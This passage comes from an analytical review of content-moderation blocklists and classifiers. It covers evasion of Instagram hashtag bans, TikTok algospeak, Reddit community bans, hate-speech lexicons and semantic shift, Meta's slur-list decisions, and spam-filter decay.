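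Among the 200 most popular hashtags in these posts, the team found 17 that Instagram had banned or put behind an advisory. They wrote search patterns to match variant spellings of each tag, then checked the matches by hand. They found 672 variants, an average of about 40 per tag, though one tag had 107. About 2.4 million posts contained at least one of the 17 original tags or their variants.

Of those posts, 51% had a variant and none of the original tags, so a list of the 17 originals would have missed them. That figure probably overstates the misses, because the team's searches could return posts with a working variant but not posts whose only relevant tag was banned.

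Some of the variants also have nothing to do with evasion. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) reanalyses the same posts and lists the most common variants. The top three that differ from an original by a single letter include "bulimic", the adjective for "bulimia", and "eatingdisorders", a plural. Words from other languages can also look like variants, such as "anoreksja", the Polish for "anorexia". People who use these words may never have heard of the ban. A list that matches exact spellings still misses them, but that gap existed from the day Instagram wrote the list.

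The search patterns could also miss variants, because they found only tags that resembled an original. A code word with a completely different spelling would not have been counted.

### Did the ban make things worse?

When Georgia Tech announced the 2016 study, it claimed that banning words "makes it worse". Use of the banned tags fell, but posts with variants of them received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. The posts with variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community.

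These comparisons are between different posts, often by different people, not the same people before and after the ban. The most committed members may have always posted the most disturbing material and also been the most willing to learn new tags. Posts with variant tags will also tend to be more recent, from a time when Instagram had more users who could like them.

The later analysis, by Stewart and colleagues, found a much smaller difference in likes. It compared posts by the same member and controlled for the number of hashtags, since posts with more tags are easier to find. Using a variant hashtag made no significant difference to likes or comments. Posts with more heavily altered spellings got more likes, but not more comments. If the coefficients are read as percentage changes, a variant with one altered letter was associated with about 1% more likes, and one with four alterations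 with about 5% more. Most of the original 15 to 30% may therefore come from who was posting and how many tags they used.

### How far the spellings moved

To measure how heavily people altered a tag, Stewart and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. The edit distance between "anorexia" and "anoreksya" is 3, because "x" becomes "k", "s" is inserted, and "i" becomes "y".

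| Edit distance | Number of variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Stewart and colleagues left out the remaining 40 variants, which were further from the original, because there was too little data. A post with several tags can appear in more than one row.

Variants grew more distant over time. Stewart and colleagues modelled the odds that a post contained a variant of a given distance, controlling for how long its author had been active and would stay active. For distance 4, the odds rose by about 4% a week (a coefficient of 0.041), or more than eightfold in a year. The odds for distance 1, where variants are most likely to be ordinary words, fell by about 7% a year.

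However, a few tags may account for much of this growth. The most common variant at distance 3 was a banned tag with "123" added, and two of the three most common variants at distance 4 were the same tag with "123" and an underscore added. If many people switched to these variants, the average distance would have risen sharply even if spellings weren't getting steadily stranger.

Edit distance is also a poor guide to how hard a variant is to catch. Adding "123" to a banned word counts as three edits, yet a rule that blocked every tag beginning with that word would catch it. The same rule would miss a variant with a single letter changed in the middle. It would also block #anorexiarecovery, so it would increase coverage but lose some precision.

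Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers, defined as people who had first used one of the tags less than ten weeks earlier, used variants further from the original spelling than established members did. Individuals tended to return to standard spellings the longer they stayed, but the community's spelling still drifted because each new wave of members started further from the original. People who remained active for at least ten weeks were more likely to use variants than those who soon disappeared, but only by about 4%.

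Stewart and colleagues offer three possible explanations. New members may use extreme spellings to prove that they belong, or to claim a tag as their own. Alternatively, the apparent newcomers may be people who opened another account after Instagram closed their old one and wanted to avoid a second ban. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they show when an account first used one of the tags, not when its owner joined Instagram. If the third explanation is correct, account closures made the spellings more extreme at least as much as the search ban did.

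### What the comparison with Twitter can show

Spellings might have drifted on Instagram without a ban, as slang does. To check, Stewart and colleagues collected 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the same original hashtags or variants. Twitter did not restrict these tags. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets.

The 37-point gap is not the effect of the ban. Stewart and colleagues report that the average share of Instagram posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points after April 2012. The share for the whole period, 51.9%, must lie between the averages before and after the ban, so the average after it was at least 51.9% and the average before it at least 38.8%, provided that both calculations weight posts the same way. More than a third of posts therefore contained a "variant" before there was a ban to evade, which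 fits the large number of inflections and ordinary misspellings at distance 1.

Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers found the posts. They could search for the original tags directly on Twitter but not on Instagram, so posts that used only a banned original tag are under-represented in the Instagram sample.

The change over time is better evidence. Instagram's figure rose by 13.1 points, far too much to be chance, while Twitter's changed by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But the Twitter sample is small and includes only three months from before the ban, so it could easily have missed a modest trend.

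The two platforms differ most clearly in their use of more distant spellings. Only 23 of the 4,043 tweets (0.6%) contained a variant with a distance greater than 1, compared with at least 10.4% of Instagram posts. Twitter's 140-character limit doesn't explain this, as those 23 tweets averaged about 70 characters. If heavily altered spellings were just a fashion in online writing, they probably wouldn't be so common on Instagram and almost absent from Twitter.

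The comparison with Twitter therefore makes a general trend across social media unlikely, and the ban is the most plausible cause of the heavier alterations. But the comparison can't rule out another change at Instagram around the same time. The two platforms also had different users, with somewhat more women on Instagram, and a community built around photographs may rely on tags more than one built around text. On the other hand, if people who used both platforms carried their new spellings over to Twitter, the comparison understates the ban's effect.

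### Posts that carry no hashtag

Both studies began with hashtags, so they could not find posts without them. Gerrard looked for accounts instead. Instagram blocked hashtag searches for terms such as "proana", short for "pro-anorexia", but people could still search for accounts with those terms in their usernames or profiles. Gerrard found 96 accounts this way, 74 of them public. Of the 1,612 public posts Gerrard examined, only 561 (35%) had a hashtag in the caption. On Tumblr, 218 of 1,000 posts had one.

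Even a perfect list of banned tags would therefore have missed about two thirds of these Instagram posts. The accounts may not be typical, since people who describe themselves in their profiles have less need for tags. Gerrard thinks that many users avoided tags because they knew about the moderation, but did not measure how often other Instagram users tag their posts, or how often these users did before 2012. The low rate of tagging is strong evidence that the list had limited coverage, but weaker evidence that the ban discouraged tagging.

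Members also recognised one another by signs such as shared jargon in their profiles and a certain style of photograph. Some profiles carried disclaimers such as "not-pro-anything", which Gerrard reads as partly a message to moderators, though a disclaimer can also be sincere. Gerrard stresses that posts promoting eating disorders often sit beside posts about recovery, and that people with eating disorders find support in these communities. A word list, or a moderator with a few seconds per post, would struggle to tell promotion from support.

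People also reached the posts without searching. After Gerrard viewed and saved some of them from a new account, Instagram began to recommend similar ones. When Gerrard followed the topic of bulimia on Tumblr, an automatic message just below the company's own notice offering support said that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on the account's home page. The companies had applied their lists only to search, so these gaps came from incomplete coverage rather than from changes in language.

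### Harmless words as cover

Users have also continued to evade automatic filters on TikTok, where they discuss forbidden subjects using substitute words and altered spellings, usually called algospeak. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues, 2024) studied 14,816 videos about body image, dieting and eating disorders. Of the 612 hashtags that appeared at least 30 times, it classed ten as attempts to evade moderation. The true number is probably much higher, because that threshold would exclude most new variants, which have not had time to spread.

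The five most common of the ten tags often appeared on videos that encouraged recovery. TikTok had blocked the correctly spelled tag #edrecovery ("ed" stands for "eating disorder"), which may be why people who wanted to talk about recovery misspelled it. Others may have made typing errors. Adding these misspellings to the blocklist would mostly add false alarms. Of the other five tags, TikTok had already blocked three, including the Polish word for anorexia. Many videos under a fourth, which was still searchable, glorified eating disorders.

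Algospeak is common among people who post nothing harmful. The linguist Kendra Calhoun told Yates, an editor at the University of Illinois, that the TikTok users who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples in Calhoun's research came from Black, transgender or queer users. Some of their substitutes stay in use after the filter that prompted them no longer applies. "Unalive", for "kill", spread from TikTok to Twitter, and "le dollar bean" began when TikTok's text-to-speech feature misread "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian". An unfamiliar spelling therefore shows that somebody expected a filter to flag the usual word, but it is weak evidence of whether the post is harmful.

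Ordinary hashtags that acquire a coded meaning are harder for a blocklist to handle than misspellings. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, give two examples: "#3D", which is code for "ED" but normally refers to three-dimensional design, and "#edsheeran", which begins with those letters but normally refers to the singer Ed Sheeran. Users adopt such tags because a company cannot block them without also blocking their innocent use. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 videos under a tag promote eating disorders. Blocking the tag would catch all 1,000, but it would also block the 99,000 that don't. A company can block a misspelling that nobody else uses as soon as somebody notices it, but a blocklist cannot separate the two meanings of a popular tag even after somebody notices the second one.

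In short videos, the message may not be in the words. Shaveet and colleagues describe a video that combines elements that are harmless on their own: an empty bowl, a slow song about wanting a perfect body, the word "breakfast" on the screen and the tag "#3D". The meanings also change quickly. Images of Korean pop stars seldom carried this message before the early 2020s, but now they often do. Shaveet and colleagues propose a continuously updated collection of labelled videos, with contributions from both clinicians and people familiar with the current codes. Their paper does not measure how common such videos are, so it establishes that these methods of evasion exist but not how much they reduce moderation coverage.

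*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Content that glorified anorexia flourished on Twitter, which moderated it least, while discussion on the other two was more about recovery. This is evidence against the idea that bans only make things worse. But the study could collect only what each platform let people find. TikTok blocked some of the relevant searches, and Reddit had closed its forums promoting eating disorders in 2018, before the study's data begin. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what was hidden from the researchers as well as from users.

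### Banning communities instead of words

The best-known evidence that a ban can work comes from Reddit, a site made up of separate forums. In summer 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers, and a smaller racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed the people who had posted there. They matched each poster with a user of related forums that stayed open who had a similar account age, score from other users and number of posts.

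More of the affected users than the matched users stopped posting (21% against 10% in the r/fatpeoplehate group). Among those who stayed, the use of hateful words fell by 91% in the r/fatpeoplehate group and 81% in the other group, relative to the matched users. Hateful words did not increase significantly in the forums they moved to.

The study measured hate speech by counting words from a fixed list for each forum. An algorithm picked the 100 words most characteristic of the forum's posts before the ban, and the researchers kept only those that people used mainly in a hateful way, which left 18 for one forum and 23 for the other. Use of the words on the unfiltered lists fell by 82% and 59%. With either version of the lists, this method can't distinguish people who stopped using hate speech from people who switched to other words. It would have made Instagram's ban look like a success, because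 people did largely stop using the banned tags.

Reddit's users had less reason to disguise their words, since Reddit had banned two forums rather than specific words. But each forum had its own slang, which members might have dropped after they scattered, even if their attitudes stayed the same. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) reports less encouraging results for r/fatpeoplehate. Former members became less active and failed to rebuild the forum. Other users downvoted fewer of their comments, but more of their comments contained hateful speech.

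Another problem is that the count before the ban included posts in the forums that Reddit then closed. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out that earlier studies therefore combined the loss of the place where people used the words with a change in how they wrote elsewhere. They studied Reddit's larger ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020 and counted only comments outside those forums. Affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs there. This is a much smaller effect, though it concerns different forums and a different word list. It held when the researchers compared people within the same discussion, so it was not only due to users moving to politer forums. The word list includes common altered spellings but, as the researchers acknowledge, cannot detect hateful statements made in ordinary words.

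Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) studied the same closures in *The Great Ban* using toxicity, a broader measure that also covers rude language that isn't hateful. They found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit and that those who remained became 6.6% less toxic on average. But about 5% of users became much more toxic, with increases of over 70%.

Even at 20%, the Reddit result is better than anything reported for Instagram's tags, and the form of the ban may explain why. Anyone who finds a hashtag's new spelling can use it at once, whereas members of a banned forum have to gather again in a new one. After the 2015 ban, users did set up copies under variants of the old name, such as r/fatpeoplehate2. Reddit's staff closed some of them before they could grow, and the others died out within weeks. A new name gave a forum little protection because the staff were judging its purpose. Some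 members moved to another site, Voat, where Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames identical to those of former r/fatpeoplehate users. They concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

Instagram's measures resemble Reddit's quarantines more than its bans. A quarantine hides a forum from search results and the front page and warns visitors before they enter, whereas a ban removes the forum and all its old posts (*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, 2020). Earlier research summarised in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that quarantines greatly reduced the number of new people joining but changed existing members' behaviour little.

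Gerrard suspects that Instagram's ban was similarly meant to protect curious people who had not yet joined these communities. If so, the number of variants and the likes they received are the wrong test, because both mostly describe people who were already members. The relevant figure would be how many people searched for a banned tag, found nothing and gave up, but none of these studies had access to the Instagram search records needed to measure it.

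## Lists of hateful words and words that change meaning

Instagram's users respelled banned tags without changing what they meant. The meaning of a hateful word can also change while its spelling stays the same. A lexicon then still matches posts that contain the word, but the share of those posts that are insults changes.

### How people compile the lists and who still updates them

The Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that works to prevent mass atrocities, launched Hatebase in March 2013 to help researchers detect the early stages of genocide. According to The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase*, users could classify hateful words and record "sightings" of them in particular places. In an appeal for volunteers, The Sentinel Project later reported over 650,000 sightings of more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages. That averages about 12 terms per language, so the list must have had large gaps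 in many of them.

The Sentinel Project's *pilotfish with eggplant* (2019) says that Hatebase's software used weighted rules to estimate the probability that a post used a word hatefully, rather than treating every match as hate speech. The estimate rose if an inflammatory adjective came before the word, if a phrase such as "you're a" directed it at somebody, or if the post contained insults, xenophobic phrases or emojis that often accompany hate speech. The software also tried to identify the language, because "broad", an old insult for a woman in English, means "nation" in Breton. This approach lets a list include an ambiguous word without the software flagging every use of it, but somebody also has to keep the supporting phrases up to date.

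According to a notice on Hatebase, its owners retired it in 2022, deleted the user data and left the site online as an archive. The Sentinel Project's page about it still has the description "in active development", so a researcher could mistake the frozen list for a current one. Researchers still use its words. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) took 2,589 entries from it.

HurtLex began as a list of more than 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. The list included slurs, words that carry stereotypes, and neutral words that people can turn into insults. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018) used a multilingual dictionary database to translate it into 53 languages. They first had to decide which senses of each word to translate. "Finocchio", for example, can mean fennel, a metro station in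 Rome or, as an insult, a gay man. Two experts sorted 200 senses as offensive, neutral or not offensive, and agreed on 87.6% of them. After the team split the neutral category in two, another pair of experts agreed on only 61%. With this much disagreement, a word's label could easily change between editions just because a different person judged it, even if its meaning stayed the same.

The HurtLex project offers versions up to 1.2 on its page and invites native speakers to add missing words and remove wrong ones, so whether a language gets an update depends on volunteers. The page describes two revisions, of the Greek and Italian lists, both from 2022.

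*Explain the Flag* (2026) uses Wiktionary, the dictionary that anyone can edit, as a source partly because it has a more active community. The paper's search yielded 11,310 English terms, 3,749 French ones and 965 Greek ones. These differences probably reflect the number of volunteers in each language more than the number of insults. Each entry in the resulting vocabularies describes a word's harmless meanings as well as its offensive ones. But a vocabulary copied from Wiktionary doesn't include later changes unless its owners repeat the search.

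### When to list a word with two meanings

"Snowflake" means a crystal of snow, but it is also an insult for someone the speaker considers too easily offended. In Britain, "gammon" means cured ham, but since the late 2010s it has also been an insult for a red-faced, usually older white man with right-wing views. Like "beta", these words cause false alarms if a blocklist includes them and missed insults if it doesn't.

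Which choice does less harm depends mainly on how often people use the word as an insult. Suppose that a word appears n times and that a share p of those uses are insulting. Leaving it off the list causes p × n misses, if no other rule catches those posts. Adding it causes (1 − p) × n false alarms. If one false alarm does as much harm as k misses, adding the word reduces the total harm only when p > k(1 − p), or:

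p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If flagging a harmless use is as bad as missing an insulting one, a word belongs on the blocklist only when more than half of its uses are insulting. That threshold rises to 91% if a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss, and falls to 9% if a miss is ten times worse.

Semantic shift changes p, the share of a word's uses that are insults. In the tweets that McGillivray and colleagues collected, none of the 49 uses of "beta" in 2019 were insults. In 2020, eight were, out of either 56 or 67 uses (the paper gives both totals), so p was between 12% and 14%. Someone who considered misses ten times worse than false alarms should therefore have left "beta" off the list in 2019 and added it in 2020, while someone who considered the errors equally bad should have left it off in both years. With only eight insults in the sample, the true share could be quite different.

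A slur moves in the other direction when the people it targets start to use it with pride. "Queer" was a common insult for gay people, and many gay people now use it to describe themselves. As p falls, the listed word causes more false alarms, mainly for the group that the list should protect. Because p also differs between communities, a word can belong on one forum's list but not on another's.

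Other words were ambiguous from the start. Techdirt's *Facebook Struggles To Correctly Moderate The Word 'Hoe'* (2021) describes how Facebook deleted posts about Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon, because "hoe" is also an insult for a woman. Facebook apologised but then removed a comment in a gardening group of more than 8,000 members that recommended a "Push pull hoe!" After the second incident, Facebook added human moderators to check automated decisions on such words.

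Another option is to remove ambiguous words. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, did this before using existing lexicons to look for new hateful words. The lexicons contained words such as "India", which would have led their method to add the names of other countries. Removing such words protects precision, but the cleaned list cannot catch insults that depend on ordinary words.

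### Slurs and neutral words on the same list

Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons*, examined how twelve English lexicons treat words about gender and sexual minorities. They compiled 115 such terms from online glossaries and similar sources. Two annotators, one of whom identified as queer, classed 28 as pejorative and the other 87 as not pejorative.

The lexicon with the largest overlap, from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), contained 23% of the 115 terms. All twelve together contained 41%. These figures do not measure coverage, because most of the 115 terms are not insults. A perfect list of slurs would contain all 28 pejorative terms and none of the others, which is an overlap of only 24%. The results for the two groups of terms are more informative:

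| Lexicon | Pejorative terms included (of 28) | Non-pejorative terms included (of 87) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiktionary | 54% | 3% |
| Surge AI | 50% | 1% |
| CMU | 46% | 16% |
| Hatebase | 29% | 2% |
| HurtLex | 25% | 7% |

Even the best lexicon missed almost half of the pejorative terms. The CMU list had nearly as many of these terms as Wiktionary, but it also included 14 words that are not insults. Across the twelve lexicons, "gay" and "queer" appeared more often than some unambiguous insults. Such words may help identify whom a post is about, but a program that treats every entry as an insult will flag people who are describing themselves.

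Ramesh and colleagues also checked whether each lexicon treated similar groups alike. They used the words "gay", "lesbian" and "trans" and a slur for each. A lexicon lost points if, for example, it included the slurs for gay men and lesbians but not the one for transgender people. HurtLex scored lowest, at 56%. Only two lexicons scored 100%, and neither contained any of the three neutral words.

The study looked at each lexicon only once, so it cannot show which gaps existed from the start and which appeared as usage changed. It also did not test the lists on real posts, where omitting a rarely used slur would reduce coverage only slightly but listing "gay" could cause a great many false alarms.

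### From 21,263 entries to 19

Franzese and colleagues wanted a test set of words that had gained or lost an insulting sense while keeping an ordinary one. They merged nine lexicons, including Hatebase, HurtLex and Wiktionary's lists of derogatory terms. The lexicons had about 30,000 entries in total, which merging reduced to 21,263.

| Step | Terms left |
|---|---|
| Merge the nine lexicons | 21,263 |
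| Remove plurals, words of fewer than four letters and words without a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both an insulting and a neutral sense that occur in old newspapers and in recent posts | 2,503 |
| Ask a small language model to confirm both senses from the definitions | 522 |
| Keep words that two larger models both identified as shifted | 23 |
| Review by hand | 19 |

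The newspapers were American and dated from 1770 to 1964. The posts dated from 2001 to 2024 and came mostly from extremist forums. The researchers kept only words that appeared at least four times in each collection, appeared at most 100,000 times in total, and had no more than 30 definitions.

The researchers next gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, each word's definitions and asked whether they included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. They withheld the word itself because models tend to treat a term that is offensive today as if it always was. All 2,503 words had both kinds of meaning according to Wiktionary's labels, but the model rejected 79% of them. It rejected only 3% when the prompt also included two worked examples and some quotations. The researchers chose the stricter version because the other kept too many words that were outside the project's scope. The drop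 to 522 words therefore depends heavily on how they wrote the prompt.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 then sorted the 522 words in two roles, as a linguist of the early 20th century and as a present-day specialist in online abuse. A word counted as shifted if a model labeled it hateful in only one role. The answers were unstable, with two runs of the same model sharing about 20% of their words on average and runs of different models about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and pooled its answers, which gave 48 words for one model and 36 for the other. They kept the 23 words on both lists; accepting words from either list would have given 61. Finally, they removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan" by hand.

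As a check, they had picked five words in advance that they were sure had changed meaning, and all five reached the final list. But the prompt for the historical role gave one of the five, "snowflake", as an example of a word that was not offensive at the time. The prompt also used another of the 19 terms this way. This gave the models half of the answer for both words, so finding them is weak evidence that the method works.

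The 19 terms are 0.09% of the 21,263 entries, but that is not the share of hateful words that have changed meaning. The entries include plurals, rare words and slurs that never had a harmless sense. The filters also removed or never considered many words that have shifted. The 19 terms omit "gammon" and "beta" and include only three of the 21 shifted words that McGillivray and colleagues identified: "karen", "ratchet" and "snowflake". Every candidate had to come from an existing lexicon and have an insulting sense in Wiktionary, so the method could not find the shifts that cause the most misses, which are those that the compilers of these sources overlooked.

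One very common insult appears only 369 times in a modern collection of about 50 million posts, so few that the search may have covered only part of the collection. If so, the minimum of four uses could have excluded words that belonged on the list.

All 19 terms moved from neutral to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their newspaper sources, which rarely printed slurs, so a slur that later became harmless would have left little trace. The list also does not date the shifts. It includes both "swine", which English speakers have used as an insult for centuries, and "karen", which became one only recently. The list therefore cannot show how many words shift in a year, which someone would need to know to decide how often to review a lexicon.

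The earlier figure of 2,503 is more useful for judging how common ambiguity is. At least 37% of the 6,696 words with a structured Wiktionary entry had both an insulting and a neutral sense. Some of the neutral senses are rare, and many of the words have been ambiguous for generations. Still, anyone who uses one of these lexicons as a blocklist should expect a large share of its entries to have harmless uses.

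### Adding the year to a word list

McGillivray and colleagues tested whether information about recent shifts in word meaning could help an older detector. They used an existing program that classified tweets as offensive or not, partly by using a list of offensive words. They trained it on 13,240 tweets, mostly from 2019, and tested it on 3,887 from 2020.

To find words that had shifted, they represented each word as a series of numbers calculated from the words around it. They did this separately for tweets from 2019 and 2020, and a large distance between a word's two representations suggested that its use had changed. They also calculated how much more often the word appeared in negative tweets:

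polarity change = (negative share in 2020 − negative share in 2019) ÷ negative share in 2019

Multiplying the two scores gave high values to words that had both changed in use and become more negative. The program then used the highest product and the highest polarity change in each tweet as extra signals.

| | Original program, trained on 2019 tweets | With the new signals, trained on 2019 tweets | Original program, trained on 2020 tweets |
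|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for offensive tweets | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| Coverage of offensive tweets | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Macro F1 combines precision and coverage, averaged over offensive and harmless tweets. On this measure, the updated program did as well as one trained on 2020 tweets, and the paper presents this as evidence that a detector can keep up without new labelled data. But the new signals improved only precision, not coverage, even though they were added to catch new insults the program was missing. Training on 2020 tweets did raise coverage, but that training set had about 6.2 million tweets, so the gain may come from its size as well as its date.

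Even the gain in precision may not come from the information about shifts. The best version of the program also used the average length of the offensive words in a tweet and dropped an older set of sentiment scores, and the reported results do not separate the effects of these changes.

The method for detecting shifts would also work less well in practice than in the main test. At a cut-off of 0.5, it recognised 87% of the shifted words and wrongly flagged none of the stable words chosen for comparison. But the median score among all the other words in the tweets was 0.52, so more than half of them would have been flagged as changed, too many for a moderator to review.

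One year may have been too short for a clear result. The 21 words had to appear as insults more often in 2020 than in 2019, but the insulting sense was not necessarily new. "Gammon" and "snowflake", two of the 21, were already insults before 2019. In the error analysis, the two annotators agreed on the cause of 45 misses, and 20 of these involved an offensive word missing from the program's list. Only some of those words had recently changed meaning, so a fuller list would probably have helped more than tracking changes in meaning over that year.

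### Meta's slur lists

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, keeps separate lists of slurs for different markets. Outsiders know about these lists largely through the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. In *South Africa Slurs* (2021), the Board upheld the removal of a post containing two words on the list for Sub-Saharan Africa.

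Meta keeps a separate list of slurs for each market, which is a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Separate lists suit words whose meaning varies by place, but posts cross borders. In 2022 the Oversight Board considered an Instagram post that displayed Arabic insults for effeminate men in order to reclaim them. Meta had removed the post, even though its rules allow people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way. The Board ruled for the user and found it unclear whether a word on one market's list was also banned elsewhere. It recommended that Meta publish how it creates and enforces the lists, and Meta has since explained more of the process.

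Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) describes yearly audits of the company's word lists, with extra audits around elections and during crises. Regional experts review each list and suggest words to add or remove. Policy staff then weigh the harm a word does against the legitimate speech a ban would remove, and consult outside experts. Two recent cases show how this process can ban too much or too little.

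In Kenya, the word "tugeges" spread during the 2022 election as an insult for voters from the Kikuyu ethnic group. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024. In early 2025 an automated system removed a comment that used the word for a politician's supporters, and a human moderator rejected the user's appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the word had by then also come to mean people of any ethnicity who follow politicians blindly. Meta took it off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it.

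The word was on the list for about 18 months, and the Board thought it had arguably stopped qualifying as a slur before Meta added it. If Meta's yearly audit covered the Swahili list in 2024, it did not correct the mistake. The 2025 audit began only after Meta had removed the word. Meta also told the Board that how often it audits the lists depends on its resources, so the audits may not always be yearly.

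The evidence for the shift came from experts and public comments, not from a count of actual uses. In June 2024 Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission still warned that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", though the commission did not class it as hate speech. Both senses were probably in use, and a sample of posts from before and after the listing would have shown which was more common.

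In its December 2025 ruling, the Board recommended warning users before they post something that may break the rules. Meta replied in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) that it already had comparable measures, including a short course that lets users erase a first strike. More than 7.1 million Facebook users viewed the notice offering the course over three months in early 2025, and over 80% of those who started the course completed it. The course may help people who broke a sound rule, but it cannot help Meta discover that a rule is out of date. It could even hide such errors if people take the course instead of appealing, since an appeal exposed the error in this case.

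The Oversight Board found that Meta's slur list for Poland was missing "murzyn", an old Polish word for a Black person that some speakers still consider neutral. The Polish Language Council called the word pejorative in 2020 and advised against using it in public, and the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive. Meta considered adding it to the list in 2023 but decided not to, arguing that the word had historically been neutral and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. Before the 2024 European elections, a far-right alliance used the word in a post that received about 170,000 views. Ten users reported the post, but Meta left it up.

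In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority called the word a slur and recommended listing it. A minority thought being offensive was not enough and wanted clearer evidence that the word inherently excludes and intimidates people. In June 2025, Meta said it had begun a new assessment. The disagreement is partly about Meta's definition of a slur, so better data on how people use the word would not settle it completely.

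Meta now requires a second sign of harm before it removes some ambiguous words. It used to remove "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr", when people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta's Oversight Board objected that the word has other meanings and that the policy restricted too much speech. In July 2024 Meta decided to remove the word only when it appears with other content that breaks the rules. *Meta asks its oversight board for help in updating its ban* quotes the company's finding that, in a test, this approach still caught "the most potentially harmful content". The quote does not give the number of posts that the narrower rule missed, so it is hard to judge how much coverage Meta gave up.

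Reclaimed slurs still cause disputes. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) concerns five cases the Board decided in June 2026. In one, a drag queen on a Greek podcast described himself with a slur for gay men. The word alone cannot show that the exception applies, because an attacker could use it too. Emojis present a similar problem. In February 2026 the Board ruled on posts that used them to attack Black people. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* explains that the company prohibits using emojis to compare people to animals but has to recognise the comparison from context.

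## Do trained classifiers decay too?

A word list cannot take context into account, so a common response is to replace it with a classifier, a program that learns from examples. People label many messages as harmful or harmless, and the program works out how much weight to give each feature, such as a word or a short run of letters, so nobody has to think of the words in advance. Email providers and newspapers use classifiers, as do AI developers, whose guard models screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. But the weights stay the same until somebody retrains the program, so a neglected classifier could decay just as a neglected list does.

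To test for decay, researchers can either keep the test messages the same and train the classifier on older and older examples, or train it once and test it on later and later messages. The second method is closer to real use, but the score may fall only because the later messages are harder to classify or fewer of them are harmful.

### A spam filter trained on old mail

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, divided 160,000 messages sent to one person over about eight months into eight sets by date. They always tested on the newest set, and trained a filter on the month just before it, then on the month before that, and so on. The filter learned a weight for each run of four characters near the start of a message, including the headers, which record how the message travelled.

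The error measure, 1-AUC, is the chance that the filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. The error was 0.02%, or one pair in 5,000, with the most recent training mail. It rose to 0.2% with the second-oldest set but was 0.1% with the oldest, so the age of the training mail was not the only factor.

The researchers also found that updating only the spam or only the legitimate mail in the training set gave worse results than leaving both old. With new spam and old legitimate mail, the filter let almost no spam through but wrongly flagged far more legitimate messages, even when the legitimate examples were only a month or two old. This combination is tempting because new spam is much easier to collect than new legitimate mail.

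The cause was date-related clues. If all the recent examples are spam and all the old ones are legitimate, any sign that a message is recent also looks like a sign of spam. To find the clues, the researchers trained the same filter to tell new mail from old. Deleting the dates in the headers made no measurable difference. The filter was also using the names and software versions of mail servers, message identifiers generated from the clock, time zones that showed daylight saving time, and phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year".

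Once the researchers had removed these clues, a filter trained on new legitimate mail and old spam worked nearly as well as one trained on new mail of both kinds, and much better than one trained on old mail of both kinds. Removing the clues also didn't make the filter less accurate when it was trained on recent mail. Deleting the headers solved the problem too, but it raised the error about tenfold.

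Decay was much smaller in a second person's mailbox, which had about 207,000 messages over 11 months. The error rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005% to 0.05%, so there may have been no decay. Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that a filter trained on fairly old mail can sometimes remain acceptable. However, their experiments covered less than a year, whereas the SpamAssassin release that caught 2% of the most common kind of spam was up to six years old.

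### A newspaper's comments before and during the pandemic

Researchers often test a classifier by setting aside a random part of their data and training on the rest. The classifier then learns from messages written in the same weeks as the test messages or later, which is impossible in real use. In a chronological test, the classifier trains only on messages from before the test period.

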